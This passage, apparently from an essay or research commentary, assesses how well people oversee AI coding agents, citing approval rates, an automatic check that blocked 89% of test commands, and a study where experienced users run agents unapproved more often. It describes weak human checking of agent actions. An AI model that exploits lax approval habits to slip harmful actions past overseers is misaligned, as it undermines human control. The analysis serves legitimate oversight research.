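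The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The result is still much stronger evidence of poor checking than the 97% approval rate, because the right answer was known.

An earlier log study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets a similar habit more favourably. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

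That is plausible, but an agent that runs without approvals also gives people more opportunities to interrupt it. Some interruptions (17%) happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, not because it had made an error. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. To judge whether experienced users oversee the agent well, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions those users stopped and how many they missed.
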